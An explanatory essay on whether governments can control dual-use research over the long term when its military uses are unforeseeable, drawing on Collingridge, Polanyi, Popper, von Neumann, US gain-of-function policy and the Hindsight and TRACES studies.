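# Can governments control research over the long term when its military uses cannot be foreseen?

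## What would it mean to control research with unforeseen weapons uses?

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. According to Harris, Acton and Lin in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, scientists and officials began looking for ways to restrain it shortly after the atomic bombings of 1945, turned their attention to biology in the late 1960s and now ask similar questions about information technology. Research control is any government measure that decides which research people may do, fund, publish or share. It differs from a ban on using a finished weapon, although governments often want both.

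Research is hard to control largely because governments have to act before its military uses are clear. Physicists studied the atom for its own sake before anyone built a bomb from their results. A government that wants to restrict the dangerous part of a field has to identify it while the research is still under way, or restrict much harmless science too. If it waits until it is sure, the knowledge may already have spread.

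### Two meanings of "dual use"

The European Commission applies the term "dual use" to goods, software and technology that have both civil and military purposes, and US export rules use a similar definition. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a common solvent that is occasionally used in cosmetics, but it is also a starting material for mustard gas, as an article in The Conversation explains. A government that defines dual use this way may not object to either kind of use. It writes export rules because it wants its own industry and army to have the technology but wants to keep it from certain other countries. The members of the Australia Group, 42 nations when the article appeared, jointly control exports of materials that a buyer might turn into chemical weapons.

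In a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, the US National Academy of Sciences defined "dual use" differently, as technologies that people can use for human betterment but also misuse for bioterrorism. An export list does little to prevent such misuse, because the person responsible may be a colleague, a thief or a reader of the published paper. Officials have to ask whether an experiment's benefit outweighs the harm it might cause, and so whether anyone should do it at all. Analysts at the University of Maryland widened the definition further to include accidents.

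Dividing uses of research into civilian and military does not separate the good from the bad. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, object to treating civilian uses as good and military ones as bad, and give the example of a brain scanner that checks service personnel for blast damage. The distinction between attack and defence is even less clear. From 1997 to 2000, American researchers set out to recreate Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The US maintains that the purpose was to learn how to protect people from them, but people disagree about whether the work was defensive or breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

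*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, uses the 2004 report to illustrate a shift in official concern from technologies to research itself. The shift made foresight much more important. A customs officer can check a drum of thiodiglycol against a list, but an official reviewing a research proposal has to judge something that does not exist yet.

### Where a government can act

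Between the first idea and the finished weapon there are at least seven points at which a government can step in.

- It can refuse money. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funds from "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.
- It can choose among projects. Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, required applicants to show that their work had an exclusive focus on civil applications, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* recounts.
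- It can keep what it knows secret. In 1946 a US committee under Dean Acheson proposed to release atomic knowledge in stages, with the construction of the bomb last. The proposal stands in the letter that opens *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues.
- It can lean on publication. The 2026 US policy suggests that journals put manuscripts about potentially dangerous experiments through stricter review than ordinary peer review.
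- It can restrict people. A Norwegian court sentenced a professor to eight months in prison for giving four Iranian doctoral candidates access to a scanning electron microscope without an export licence. A higher court acquitted him, because the work was basic research and the know-how was already public. Håvard Rustad Markussen tells the story in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*.
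- It can restrict materials. From 13 October 2026 a US standard expects companies that sell DNA by mail order to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, and no longer only those that resemble entries on a government list, according to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.
- It can restrict the use of the result. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals as weapons but makes an exception for law enforcement, including riot control.

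Controlling use is not research control in the strict sense, but it needs the least foresight. An official who refuses to fund a project must have some idea of where it may lead. A rule about use can wait until there is something to use, although by then the knowledge exists. A purpose-based ban, which forbids anything made for a hostile purpose, even covers weapons that nobody has invented. *The Limits of Dual Use* points out that others can later turn benign work to hostile ends, so rules about a researcher's intentions do little to help.

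### Who has to foresee what

Specific foresight means knowing in advance which weapon a line of research will lead to, and roughly how. A reviewer has something close to it when a proposal sets out to make a virus more transmissible. General foresight means knowing that a field may yield a certain kind of weapon without knowing the route or the date. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues explained that fusing light nuclei releases energy, as in the sun, but wrote that "we may very well never learn" to duplicate the necessary conditions on earth. The United States detonated a fusion device in 1952, though a bomb needs those conditions only for an instant. Sometimes there is no foresight at all. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a technique for spraying a bacterium against gypsy moths that might also serve to spray anthrax, a use that someone trying to save trees would have had little reason to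 think of.

The grade of foresight limits which tools a government can use. With specific foresight, it can try selective control, which restricts only the projects or results that reviewers judge dangerous. With general foresight, it may have to use blanket control, which restricts a whole field because nobody can identify the dangerous part. Or it can use input control, which restricts materials, equipment or computing power rather than ideas. With no foresight, it can only target hostile purposes in general.

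Formal risk assessment does not get around this. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a common recipe from the ethicists Miller and Selgelid: take the probability of each bad outcome and multiply it by how bad the outcome would be. Adding up the products gives

expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where p is a probability and d a measure of damage. Only outcomes that somebody has thought of get a term. An unforeseen weapon therefore counts as zero, and the total comes out too low by an amount that nobody can estimate.

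Lists of dangerous work have the same gap. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that no clear line separates work that could produce hazardous information from other work. It cites earlier US rules that applied only to projects involving both a listed organism and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. The US Government describes its 2026 policy as a move from lists to an assessment of risk, which covers more research but relies more on judgement.

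Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps to weigh the risks against the benefits, and an independent board reviews the project before it receives any federal money. Under the standard they apply, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely do not count, so the rule may ignore a risk that only one scientist foresees. The policy also allows penalties, including up to five years without federal life-science funds, for failing to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated. This is an odd way to encourage foresight, but it gives laboratories a reason to keep watching for such results.

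Researchers in a field can also know things that their government does not. Barnard and colleagues thought that any agency that only inspected would fail for this reason, because inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. They wanted the controlling agency to do research itself and to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it.

### The Collingridge dilemma and warning time

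In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its best-known form, as a dilemma of information and power. Early in a technology's life, control would be easy, but people do not know enough about the technology's harmful consequences to justify it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

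Collingridge proposed remedies for this dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite it skip them. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices they can correct later, and to learn from similar past decisions when facts about the new technology are missing. This advice is less suited to weapons knowledge than to power stations, because a ministry that can close a plant cannot make readers forget a published method.

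For weapons, then, the useful quantity is warning time, the interval between the moment a weapons use becomes credible and the moment the knowledge it needs is widely held. Institutions can impose control in time only if warning time is longer than the time they need to act. Barnard and colleagues included a version of this condition in their criteria for atomic control, which required danger signals early enough for other nations to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, makes a similar comparison. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency's inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material in roughly the time a state would need to convert it into weapon parts. That time is easier to estimate than in most cases because the weapon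 is already well understood.

In an invented example, a laboratory publishes a cheap process for making a light ceramic, meant for engine parts. In year 4, a defence engineer shows convincingly that the same ceramic would make a new kind of missile practical. By year 10, groups in thirty countries can run the process from the open literature, so the warning time is six years. If the government needs one year to check the claim, two to pass a licensing law and one to staff an office, it finishes in four years, with two to spare. But if the law is useless unless two rival states also adopt it, and the talks add three years, the total is seven years and control arrives a year too late. The plan could have worked if a vaguer worry in year 2 had been enough to start the talks early.

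It is hard to measure how quickly institutions respond, but US policy on gain-of-function research gives one example. A presidential order of 5 May 2025 gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and gives agencies up to 180 more days to issue their guidance. The National Institutes of Health announced only two days after the order that it would not consider new grants for such research (Reason, 2025). A funder can therefore stop considering new grants almost at once, but a lasting rule took more than a year, even in a single country and for a danger that officials had been writing policies about since 2012.

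### What "long-term" adds

Even a control introduced in time can lapse, so a plan meant to last decades has to outlive the government that made it. The United States issued policies on dangerous biological research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and the 2026 policy replaces them all. The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* records that on 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to consider postponing such rules. *Reason* reports that the new administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

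It is harder for a government to bind its rivals than its successors. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up COCOM, a committee that kept sensitive technology and research from the Soviet bloc and China until shortly after the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, included Russia and was not aimed at any particular country. Markussen reports that Russia now often blocks consensus and that China never joined.

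New methods can also create the same danger without falling under a rule that names the old ones. The change in DNA screening is meant to address this, since a list of known sequences misses a new sequence that does the same damage. On 2 October, eleven days before the new standard was due to take effect, Ram noted that the promised guidance on how to apply it had still not appeared. The 2026 biology policy also leaves a gap, because it does not prohibit designing new biological agents purely on a computer unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part.

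### Stopping, delaying and steering

When people say that a government "controlled" a line of research, they may mean that it stopped, delayed or steered the work. Research is stopped if nobody does it, or if work under way ends for good. It is delayed if it happens later, and steered if it continues in another form, in another place or for another purpose.

While a pause in research lasts, it can look the same as a permanent stop. The US government put 18 studies on hold over safety concerns about gain-of-function work, and the January 2017 guidance allowed all of them to resume, according to The Conversation. This is evidence that governments can delay research, as is an estimate that Acheson's committee made in 1946. The committee judged that the atomic information needed for negotiations might shorten a capable nation's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year, so keeping it secret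 could delay the programme by a year at most.

The 2026 funding ban is meant to stop a category of research, but according to a footnote in the policy, ending all such research by US entities would require further legislation. Until then, a group with private money and no federal grants could continue, and the ban would have steered the work out of publicly funded laboratories rather than stopped it. The policy also deliberately steers research by requiring scientists whose projects come close to the banned category to change their experiments to stay outside it. Self-regulation by industry and universities has a weaker record. In 2018, *The Limits of Dual Use* found no demonstration that it could shape, let alone end, lines of research that raise fundamental ethical problems.

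The value of a delay depends on the warning time. In the ceramic example, secrecy that delayed the spread of the process by two years would have let the rival states finish their agreement with a year to spare, even though the research went ahead. A two-year delay would have made little difference if the talks had needed another decade.

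## Does unpredictability make control impossible?

Collingridge thought that societies could act sensibly even when they could not foresee what a technology would do. Other writers were less hopeful, and their claims combine into an argument that governments cannot control such research over the long term at all:

1. Nobody can predict the weapons uses of research.
2. Selective control requires such predictions, because officials have to know which projects to restrict.
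3. Blanket control does not require them, but it costs more than states will bear for long, and a single defecting state undoes it.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if all control is either selective or blanket, and input control and purpose-based bans are neither. But people who talk about restricting research usually mean selective or blanket control, so the argument would still rule out much of what they have in mind.

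### Why the uses might be unpredictable

In *The Republic of Science*, the physical chemist Michael Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one helper fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. Nobody knows the finished picture, so the work goes best if the most competent person decides each step. If one person directed all the helpers from the centre, the group would be no more effective than that person alone.

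In January 1945 the BBC discussion programme *Brains Trust* asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy at the expense of mass as Einstein's equation E = mc² describes. Polanyi added that Einstein could not have taken this into account when he began, because turning relativity into a bomb required a dozen or more further major discoveries. He concluded that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits are "incidental and hence doubly unpredictable".

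The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable for logical reasons. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that if knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow, because they would then know it already. He concluded that nobody can use scientific methods to predict the growth of knowledge, or any part of history that depends on it.

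A future weapon may depend on a fact that nobody has discovered yet. If a ministry could describe that fact well enough to identify the project that would find it, the ministry would already have the knowledge it wanted to keep out of the world.

### Why bans might fail

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped build the atomic bomb and later joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, took the case against bans furthest. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was that officials had worked hard to keep classified military science apart from open science, yet the separation lasted perhaps five years. A lead of a few years may be worth the trouble to an army, but a ban meant to prevent a weapon has to last. He expected any division of a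 field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years.

He also thought that competition between states would undermine a ban. A state that broke the ban could gain a military advantage over those that obeyed it, so some authority would have to enforce the ban worldwide. Von Neumann doubted that such an authority could solve anything, because nations would give it the necessary powers only after they had settled the conflicts that made it necessary. He added that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only if the disasters they feared had already happened.

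The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes a more general version of the point about competition, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism". He argues that people may have a good deal of choice about a technology in a single laboratory or over a few years, but military and economic competition narrows that choice over longer periods and among many societies, because those that turn down a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They also observe that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad. A government that closed its own laboratories would therefore still have to live with what foreign ones produced.

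Legal scholars have added objections about the law itself. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, a study of dual use in language technology, summarise five that Marchant and Pope raised in 2009 against forbidding science:

- **One country cannot enforce a ban on research abroad, and international agreements are rare.** Every nation that stated a position at the United Nations favoured a ban on cloning human babies. The attempt failed anyway, because they disagreed about whether to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research as well.
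- **Legislators write imprecise rules for fast-moving fields.** After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, bills in five American states defined human cloning so badly that they seemed to outlaw identical twins, while leaving out the technique that had produced Dolly.
- **Nobody knows which advances will have harmful applications.** Nor does anybody know which benefits a ban would prevent. In the 1960s few people would have guessed that research on certain bacterial enzymes would give biologists their basic tool for cutting DNA.
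- **Laws go out of date.** In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that at high doses about half of all chemicals might do so, but Congress did not change the law until 1996.
- **Politicians may use the law for narrow ends.** Members of Congress held up a widely supported ban on reproductive cloning in order to get a more controversial one passed with it.

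These are good reasons to distrust a badly drafted ban, but not all of them support the infeasibility argument. The twins bills failed because their drafters did not understand cloning as it already existed, and a competent biologist could easily have corrected them. Only the objection about unpredictable applications depends on the future of science. The objection about foreign laboratories would apply even if everyone could foresee the weapon.

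### Bernal's case for planned science

Polanyi was writing against a movement for central planning of science. In *Scientific Practice and Politics*, the historian Nye lists the British scientists who argued for it in the 1930s, among them J. D. Bernal, J. B. S. Haldane and Polanyi's friend Patrick Blackett. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large hall in London and resolved that scientists would no longer pursue research as an end in itself.

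Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, had made the fullest case in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). In his view, science had never governed itself as its defenders imagined. Industry and the armed forces paid for much of it and chose which work to fund, so the real alternative to planning for human needs was planning for profit and war. He also thought the existing system wasteful, with badly equipped laboratories, needless duplication and so many journals that useful results went unnoticed. He did not believe a planner could schedule discoveries. He wanted scientists to help draw up flexible plans that moved people and money towards neglected needs, and to revise them as results came in.

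Polanyi took an episode from his own experience as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on public money for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Committees of eminent scientists compiled lists, and a year later the Society sent the universities a circular with seven recommendations, including a strong school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there even mentioned it to him. But the episode is better evidence that universities ignore advice when they are free to do so.

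Bernal's point about money is harder to dismiss, and Polanyi did not really try to. He wrote that he had "merely set aside" the vast amount of work in industrial and government laboratories, where most weapons come from. According to Nye, Blackett was serving in 1935 on a committee under Henry Tizard that advised the Air Ministry on radar and other matters. Radar is a clear case of a government successfully steering physicists towards a particular result. Polanyi accepted that scientists would willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. But if governments can direct applied research this way, they can also choose not to, and that choice is a large part of research control for a government that wants to avoid a weapon.

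### Foresight improves as the weapon gets closer

The story about the broadcast is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 1945 thousands of people were working on the atomic bomb, including some of Polanyi's friends. Nye mentions that Polanyi began attending an economics seminar in 1928 with two other Hungarians, Leo Szilard and von Neumann. By the time of the broadcast, Szilard was working on the bomb project and von Neumann was advising it. Either could have answered the BBC's question if they had been allowed to. Polanyi and Russell showed that two very clever outsiders can miss a use that insiders already know about, but a government only needs one insider to see the use and tell the right official.

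Relativity is also an unusually hard place to start, because the dozen discoveries that Polanyi mentioned came between Einstein's paper and the bomb. Each one gave people a new occasion to ask where the research was heading. A government could act without foreseeing the whole route from 1905, as long as it saw enough of it while there was still time. The question is therefore how much warning it would get. Kaffee and colleagues similarly argue that the potential harms of software and data are often easier to identify after researchers have produced them.

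Researchers may also fail to foresee some uses because they don't look for them. In a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77 per cent of language technology researchers considered dual use somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46 per cent often or always thought about it. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The figures come from only 48 complete responses, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the true share who often think about dual use may be lower.

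Popper's argument has a limit too. He said himself that it did not refute every kind of social prediction, and he thought economists, for instance, could still predict what would happen under given conditions. His argument rules out describing a discovery before anyone has made it, but people can still work out what could be built from existing discoveries, and much weapons development is engineering of this sort. They can also foresee some discoveries in general terms. For example, they can expect biologists to find new ways of making a microbe more dangerous without knowing what those ways will be.

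The claim about unpredictability therefore holds for specific predictions made long in advance, but is much more doubtful for more general or shorter-term ones. How often experts get such predictions right is an empirical question, and Polanyi and Popper offered only examples as evidence.

### Imperfect selection can still buy time

Selective control also does not need perfect predictions. Suppose a government reviews 10,000 projects, ten of which would lead to a weapon. Its reviewers flag eight of the ten, but they also flag 5 per cent of the harmless projects. The government then restricts about 508 projects to catch eight dangerous ones, and misses the other two.

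If the controls were meant to keep the knowledge out of the world permanently, they have failed, because one published method is enough to spread it. If they were meant to delay it, they may have done well, since the two projects they missed might be slower or less complete than the eight they stopped, or might be in a laboratory that publishes little. The five hundred harmless projects are a real loss, but they make up only a twentieth of the field.

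Von Neumann's estimate that secrecy would last five years fits this picture quite well. He took it as a sign that separating dangerous science from the rest does not work, and he was right over the span of a century. But five years would have been ample in the invented ceramic example, where the rival states missed their deadline by one year. Delay is surely a poor substitute for a permanent ban, as he held, but a government may still benefit if the extra years let it do something lasting, such as concluding a treaty or preparing a defence.

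### Stopping science is easier than steering it

Polanyi's essay disputes that governments can guide science towards benefits, but it accepts that they can stop it: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." People who cite the essay against research control tend to overlook this concession. Polanyi warned that central direction would bring the progress of science "virtually to a standstill", but someone who fears where a field is going may see that as a way to control it.

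His example was genetics in the Soviet Union, where by his count the authorities had stopped research for twenty-five years. This counts against the claim that states will not accept the losses from blanket control for long. But the Soviet leaders were unusual in thinking that they were giving up nothing valuable, because they had adopted the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and promised better harvests without it. A government that restricts a field because the field is powerful knows what it is giving up. Geneticists in other countries also carried on throughout, so the ban damaged Soviet biology without keeping any knowledge from the world.

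Scientists themselves also close off lines of research, without forecasting how the results might be used. Polanyi described how they refuse posts, grants and publication for work they find implausible or trivial, and noted that few laboratories would take on a student of extrasensory perception. This shows that a community without a central authority can keep a whole subject out of respectable institutions for decades. But the criteria he listed were plausibility, scientific value and originality, and a discovery that makes a new weapon possible is likely to do well on all three.

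The worry about defectors remains. If n states each keep a ban in any given year with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that all of them keep it for T years is

P = qⁿᵀ

If five states can do the research and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to a ban in any given year, the ban has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. With thirty such states, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. These figures assume that states decide independently. Real states do not, and the first to break a ban would probably tempt others, but the calculation shows why the number of capable countries matters so much. A long ban is more likely to last in a field that needs a rare and expensive machine than in one that needs only a graduate student and a laboratory bench, because fewer countries can do the research.

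Polanyi's own theory suggests that one defection would not always end control, though the sum also assumes that it would. He argued that scientists working in complete isolation would soon use up the problems they could draw from existing results, and progress would stop. A state that works in secret after everyone else has left the field loses much of the help that makes open science fast. It can still read the old literature and new work in neighbouring fields, and a large country can put enough people into a closed programme for them to help one another. So defection does not always undo a ban at once, because the defector may start slowly and the other states may have some time to notice.

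### How broad is the dangerous field?

General foresight, which survives Popper's argument, is enough for blanket control. Whether this is any use depends on how much else the field contains.

Electricity shows the difficulty. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) study its military effects as an example of what happens when armies absorb a technology that the whole economy uses. They find that these effects were broad, slow to arrive and partly indirect, because an army benefits from the productivity of the industry behind it. A Victorian official could have safely predicted that electricity would have military uses, but could not have acted sensibly on that prediction, because there was no separate dangerous part to withhold and blanket control would have meant giving up electric light. Von Neumann thought that the useful and dangerous parts of a technology were normally inseparable,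 and that the more useful a technology could be, the more destabilising its effects could be.

Governments can give up research in a narrower field more easily, but general predictions about its uses may be wrong. In 1955, von Neumann expected large-scale intervention in the climate within a few decades, at a cost comparable to building the railways. He warned that the knowledge behind even the most constructive schemes would also serve "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". His warning was responsible, and he knew as much about computing the weather as anyone alive, but seventy-one years later nobody can direct the climate in the way he described. If governments had restricted atmospheric research then, they would have given up modern weather forecasts to prevent a weapon that did not arrive.

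Controlling a whole field on the basis of general foresight therefore seems most defensible when the field is small, its civilian benefits are modest or can be obtained another way, and the feared weapon is bad enough to justify some false alarms. Few fields, if any, meet all three conditions.

### Deciding with less foresight

Collingridge's preference for choices that people can correct later does not depend on better predictions. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wanted decision-makers to discover mistakes quickly and be able to repair them cheaply. He also advised them to choose systems that would still work tolerably if their assumptions failed.

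With research, the reversible choice is often to wait before publishing. Suppose that a year's wait costs society an amount c in delayed benefits. Let p be the probability that a dangerous use comes to light during the year, and H the harm that continued secrecy would then prevent. Waiting is worth it if

pH > c

If the laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 500 units, it should accept a loss of up to five units. Somebody still has to estimate p and H, but they can do this without naming the weapon, for instance by looking at how often similar fields have produced unpleasant surprises. This is better than a formula in which an unforeseen weapon counts as zero.

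However, waiting is not perfectly reversible. Research teams break up, patients who needed the result may die, and a rival laboratory may publish it in the meantime, in which case H shrinks to almost nothing. The restriction can also become hard to remove. Congress took 38 years to correct its rule on food additives, so a government that wants reversible controls probably has to write an expiry date into them.

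Von Neumann recommended something similar but even less definite. He rejected prohibition and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day to day or year to year. He thought that most first guesses about how technology will transform politics are wrong, so nobody should take any present scheme of reform too seriously. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, a forum post, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as remarking that this sounds suspiciously like the smartest man in the world admitting that he is not sure what to do.

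The remark is a little unfair, because small steps are a reasonable policy for anyone who learns from each step before taking the next. But von Neumann gave strong reasons to think that there might not be time to learn. Earlier in the same essay, he warned that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could decide a war in less time than it would take to devise a countermeasure. In an article on atomic defence, he wrote that knowing all fifty of an enemy's possible tricks and having an answer to each would not be enough, since the answers would have to come almost at the instant the tricks did. Gradual correction is much more useful against dangers that build up slowly and leave people able to recover than against a weapon whose first use is decisive.

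In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more active policy, differential technological development, under which governments would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones. The policy does not require stopping any technology for ever. If a weapon would arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fourteen, a government could close the gap by bringing the defence forward by five years, without delaying the weapon. Defectors also weaken the policy less, because a country gains from its own defences whatever its rivals do.

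One objection is that the policy also requires prediction, because someone has to say which technologies are protective, and the answer may depend on who has them. A vaccine protects a population from an epidemic, but it can also protect an army that intends to start one. Polanyi's argument also applies fully, since the policy is an attempt to shape science and not merely to stop part of it. The argument applies less to the industrial and government laboratories he excluded from it, where engineers work towards a stated purpose. Much protective technology would have to come from these laboratories.

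The objection is strongest against defences designed for one weapon, because these need almost as much specific foresight as selective control does. Broad defences need less. A good air filter removes anthrax spores from a building even if nobody foresaw the strain, the sprayer or the attacker.

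## How well have experts predicted military uses of research?

Since the 1960s, researchers have collected figures on how predictable military uses are, either by tracing finished weapons back to the research behind them or by checking old forecasts against the equipment that later appeared. A government needs to know how often experts can look at a research project and name the weapon it will lead to. Neither method measures exactly that, but the results give a rough idea of how far ahead experts could make such a judgement.

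### Tracing weapons back to research

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on science and technology since 1945. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of military scientists and engineers examined twenty systems, including the Minuteman missile, two naval mines, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. The teams looked for anything new since the previous generation of equipment, and used documents and interviews to trace each innovation to the people who first had the idea. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of an idea and the work that tested it, and thought a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many.

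The teams worked backwards because pilot studies had shown that people who contribute knowledge, especially at the more basic stages, seldom know about many of its eventual applications. If the teams had started by asking scientists how their results would be used, they would have missed much of the research they were looking for.

Even so, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who headed the project, found that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. They classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge and not to solve an assigned problem. An official looking for research with military uses could therefore have done well just by asking who was paying for it and why. But these uses were easy to foresee because the researchers were trying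 to bring them about. Asking about funding would help a government restrain its own weapons programme, but not spot a use that nobody intended.

Even when researchers had a use in mind, their work usually had other uses. More than 80 per cent of the events had applications in more than one weapon system.

Engineers who knew exactly which weapon they were building also misjudged what research it would need. Work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 transport and the Lance missile began after mistaken assurances that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41 per cent of the events for Lance, and 60 per cent for Minuteman II, came after development had started. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed this to designers who extrapolated too optimistically from experience. An official trying to prevent a missile could hardly have listed the research it still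 required if its designers could not.

Leading specialists were not always good judges of their own field. Many important scientific contributions came from people whom their contemporaries did not recognise as experts. The teams examined a sample of these cases and found that colleagues had known about the work but disagreed sharply about its merits, and that the researcher had left the group and found new funding. In at least four such cases, the idea became a dominant technology. If a panel of the same colleagues had been asked in advance how dangerous the work might be, they could easily have dismissed it as unlikely to succeed.

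Reviewers would also have had to work quickly, because in a sample of events, the median time between having an idea and starting research on it was a few days.

### Why a longer look back changes the answer

Many scientists disliked the finding about undirected science. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, describes federal officials who doubted that Hindsight bore directly on the usefulness of basic research in general but wanted to try its methods on basic science.

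The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in the United States, commissioned a study that followed some lines of research back to the 1850s, whereas the Hindsight teams had stopped at 1945. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, traced five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by freezing them in an inert solid). About 70 per cent of the events the researchers found were "non-mission" research, which roughly corresponds to undirected science. Such research was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

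Much of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES comes from the starting date. Most of the weapons in Hindsight reached production around 1960, so research that took more than about twenty years to find a use could hardly appear in its results. The peak in research events that TRACES found would fall almost entirely outside that window. TRACES followed the history of ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s, and found the most events in the 1930s. If Hindsight had studied ferrite memory starting from 1945, it would have credited the invention almost entirely to engineers.

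The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted this limit and warned against using Hindsight to judge the long-term value of undirected research. It also reported that basic research directed at a specific problem reached weapons development about nine years after the idea, while some undirected research took twenty years or more.

TRACES is open to the opposite objection. It stopped counting at the moment of innovation and so left out the engineering that followed, of which Hindsight counted a great deal. Both studies gave every event the same weight, so the creation of the transistor, one of the few scientific events in Hindsight, counted for no more than a minor improvement to a component. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Hindsight found for the Department of Defense that directed research pays off, and TRACES found for the National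 Science Foundation that undirected research does.

Both findings can still be true, and the difference between them is useful for research control. Fifteen years before a weapon appears, most people contributing to it probably know that they are working for the military. If weapons resemble the civilian innovations in TRACES, most people who contributed thirty or more years before had no military purpose in mind and could not have told a reviewer about one.

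Some of the most important research fell in between. Many of the Hindsight weapons relied on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of the work in these fields was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew well what problems weapon designers faced. They could expect better guidance components to end up in missiles without knowing which missiles, and a government that had talked to them could have expected it too.

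### How many steps separate a paper from an invention

Almost fifty years after TRACES, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used computers to trace far more research than any team could cover through interviews. According to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, they built a network of 32 million research articles and 4.8 million US patents, linked by their citations to earlier work. For each paper, they counted the fewest citation steps to a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on.

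Of the papers cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to a later patent, a share that surprised Jones, and 61 per cent of patents led back to at least one paper. Connected papers and patents were typically two to four steps from the other group.

The 80 per cent figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pick out the dangerous papers. If most cited research eventually connects to some invention, the fact that a paper has a practical descendant does not make it unusual. The number of descendants also grows quickly with distance. If b later works cite each paper, then a paper has about

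bᵈ

descendants after d steps, ignoring overlaps. With b = 20, that is 20 after one step but 8,000 after three. A reviewer who wants to know whether any of those 8,000 will describe a weapon has to guess at work by people who may not have started their careers yet.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that when a patent cited a paper directly, the inventor applied for the patent an average of 6.7 years after the paper appeared. For papers linked to patents less directly, the average delay rose to nearly twenty years. These figures are close to the nine years and the twenty or more in Hindsight, although the two studies used very different methods. Someone deciding whether to allow a paper to be published would therefore have to predict its uses about seven years ahead in the easiest cases and about twenty in harder ones.

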